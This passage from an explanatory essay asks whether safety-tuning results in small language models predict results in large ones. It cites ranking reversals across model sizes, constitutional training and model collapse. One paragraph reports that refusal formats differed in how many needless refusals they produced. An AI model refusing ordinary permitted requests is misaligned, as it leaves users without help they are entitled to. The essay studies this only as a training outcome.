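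Some abilities appear only above a certain size, so tests on a smaller model can't show how a safety method interacts with them. Small-model results may also mislead if small and large models refuse for different reasons. Suppose a small model refuses AdvBench prompts because of their stock phrases and a large one refuses them because it recognises the harm. Both might refuse 98% of the prompts, but a method that strengthens the reaction to stock phrases would help only the small model on new kinds of request.

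Measuring small models more carefully doesn't show whether their results will hold for large ones. If method A leads method B by 5 points at 1 billion parameters, and growing to 70 billion helps B by 8 points more than it helps A, then B ends up 3 points ahead. Testing the small models on more prompts gives a better estimate of A's initial lead but no information about how much more B gains from scale. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar reversal in tiny models trained repeatedly on a limited set of text. Repeating the text 36 times worked better than repeating it 24 times at 35 million parameters, but worse at 80 million, little more than twice the size.

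### Methods whose ranking changed with size

The clearest reversal among methods used in safety tuning comes from a study of mathematics. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems with several methods, keeping the rest of the training code the same. One method, SimPO, resembles direct preference optimization but does not compare the model with an earlier copy. The table shows the share of test problems solved.

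| Method | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| Direct preference optimization | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

Between the smaller models and the 7-billion-parameter ones, SimPO went from last to first among the five methods, and supervised fine-tuning went from first to last. The tuning method could have caused this reversal, because the 7-billion-parameter models had low-rank tuning while the smaller ones had all their weights trained. But Li tried both kinds of tuning at 3 billion parameters and found little difference, so size is the more likely cause. Part of the change came from how consistently the models formatted their answers rather than how well they reasoned. Formatting also matters for refusals, since a fixed opening phrase has a large effect on them, but nobody has shown that the five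 methods would change rank in the same way on a test of harmlessness.

In Kim and Kim's more direct comparison, rationales led to fewer needless refusals than full refusals did at every size, so a test on a small model would have identified the better of those two formats. But the ranking of full refusals and bare refusal statements reversed between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models and, in the opposite direction, between the two Llama models. Some of this may be chance, but a narrow gap in a small model did not reliably predict the ranking in a large one.

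de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested a related lesson in the other direction. Earlier work on Anthropic's Claude had found that a trained behaviour generalises better when the training data also gives the reason for it. They taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to put its answers to mathematics questions in a box. After training on examples alone, it boxed 10% of its answers to other kinds of question. When each example began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure was 95%.

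The effect therefore went in the same direction in a small model on a very simple task. But an unrelated sentence saying that the question belonged to a larger set also raised the figure, to 63%, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. A method can help both small and large models for partly different reasons, so it is risky to infer the size of the effect in one from the other.

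Constitutional training may well compare less favourably with other methods in weak models, because it relies on a model's own judgement of harm. The model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles, then learns from an AI's choices between pairs of answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues compared such AI judgements with those of a preference model trained on human choices, using 438 pairs of responses. The AI judgements improved with model size, and the trend suggested that above 52 billion parameters they would be competitive with the preference model. On this evidence, human feedback should have a clear advantage when the judge is a small model, and the advantage should shrink as the judge grows, but the comparison did not show the ranking of the two methods reversing.

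Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, applied the method to Llama 3 8B. It lowered the success rate of attacks by 40.8%, so the method worked in a much smaller model, though it made the model less helpful, as in the original study. But the final model also showed clear signs of collapse, the deterioration that can follow when a model learns from its own flawed output. Zhang concludes that only larger models may be able to improve themselves this way, but testing one model size can't establish that. The experiment also used direct preference optimization instead of the original study's reinforcement learning, which could have contributed to the collapse.

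Safety results also depend on more than model size. Chacón Menke (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters criticise and revise their own harmful answers, after other developers had removed the models' tendency to refuse. The two models based on Llama became much less harmful, while Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B improved less. A result from one 8-billion-parameter model may therefore not hold even for another model of nearly the same size.
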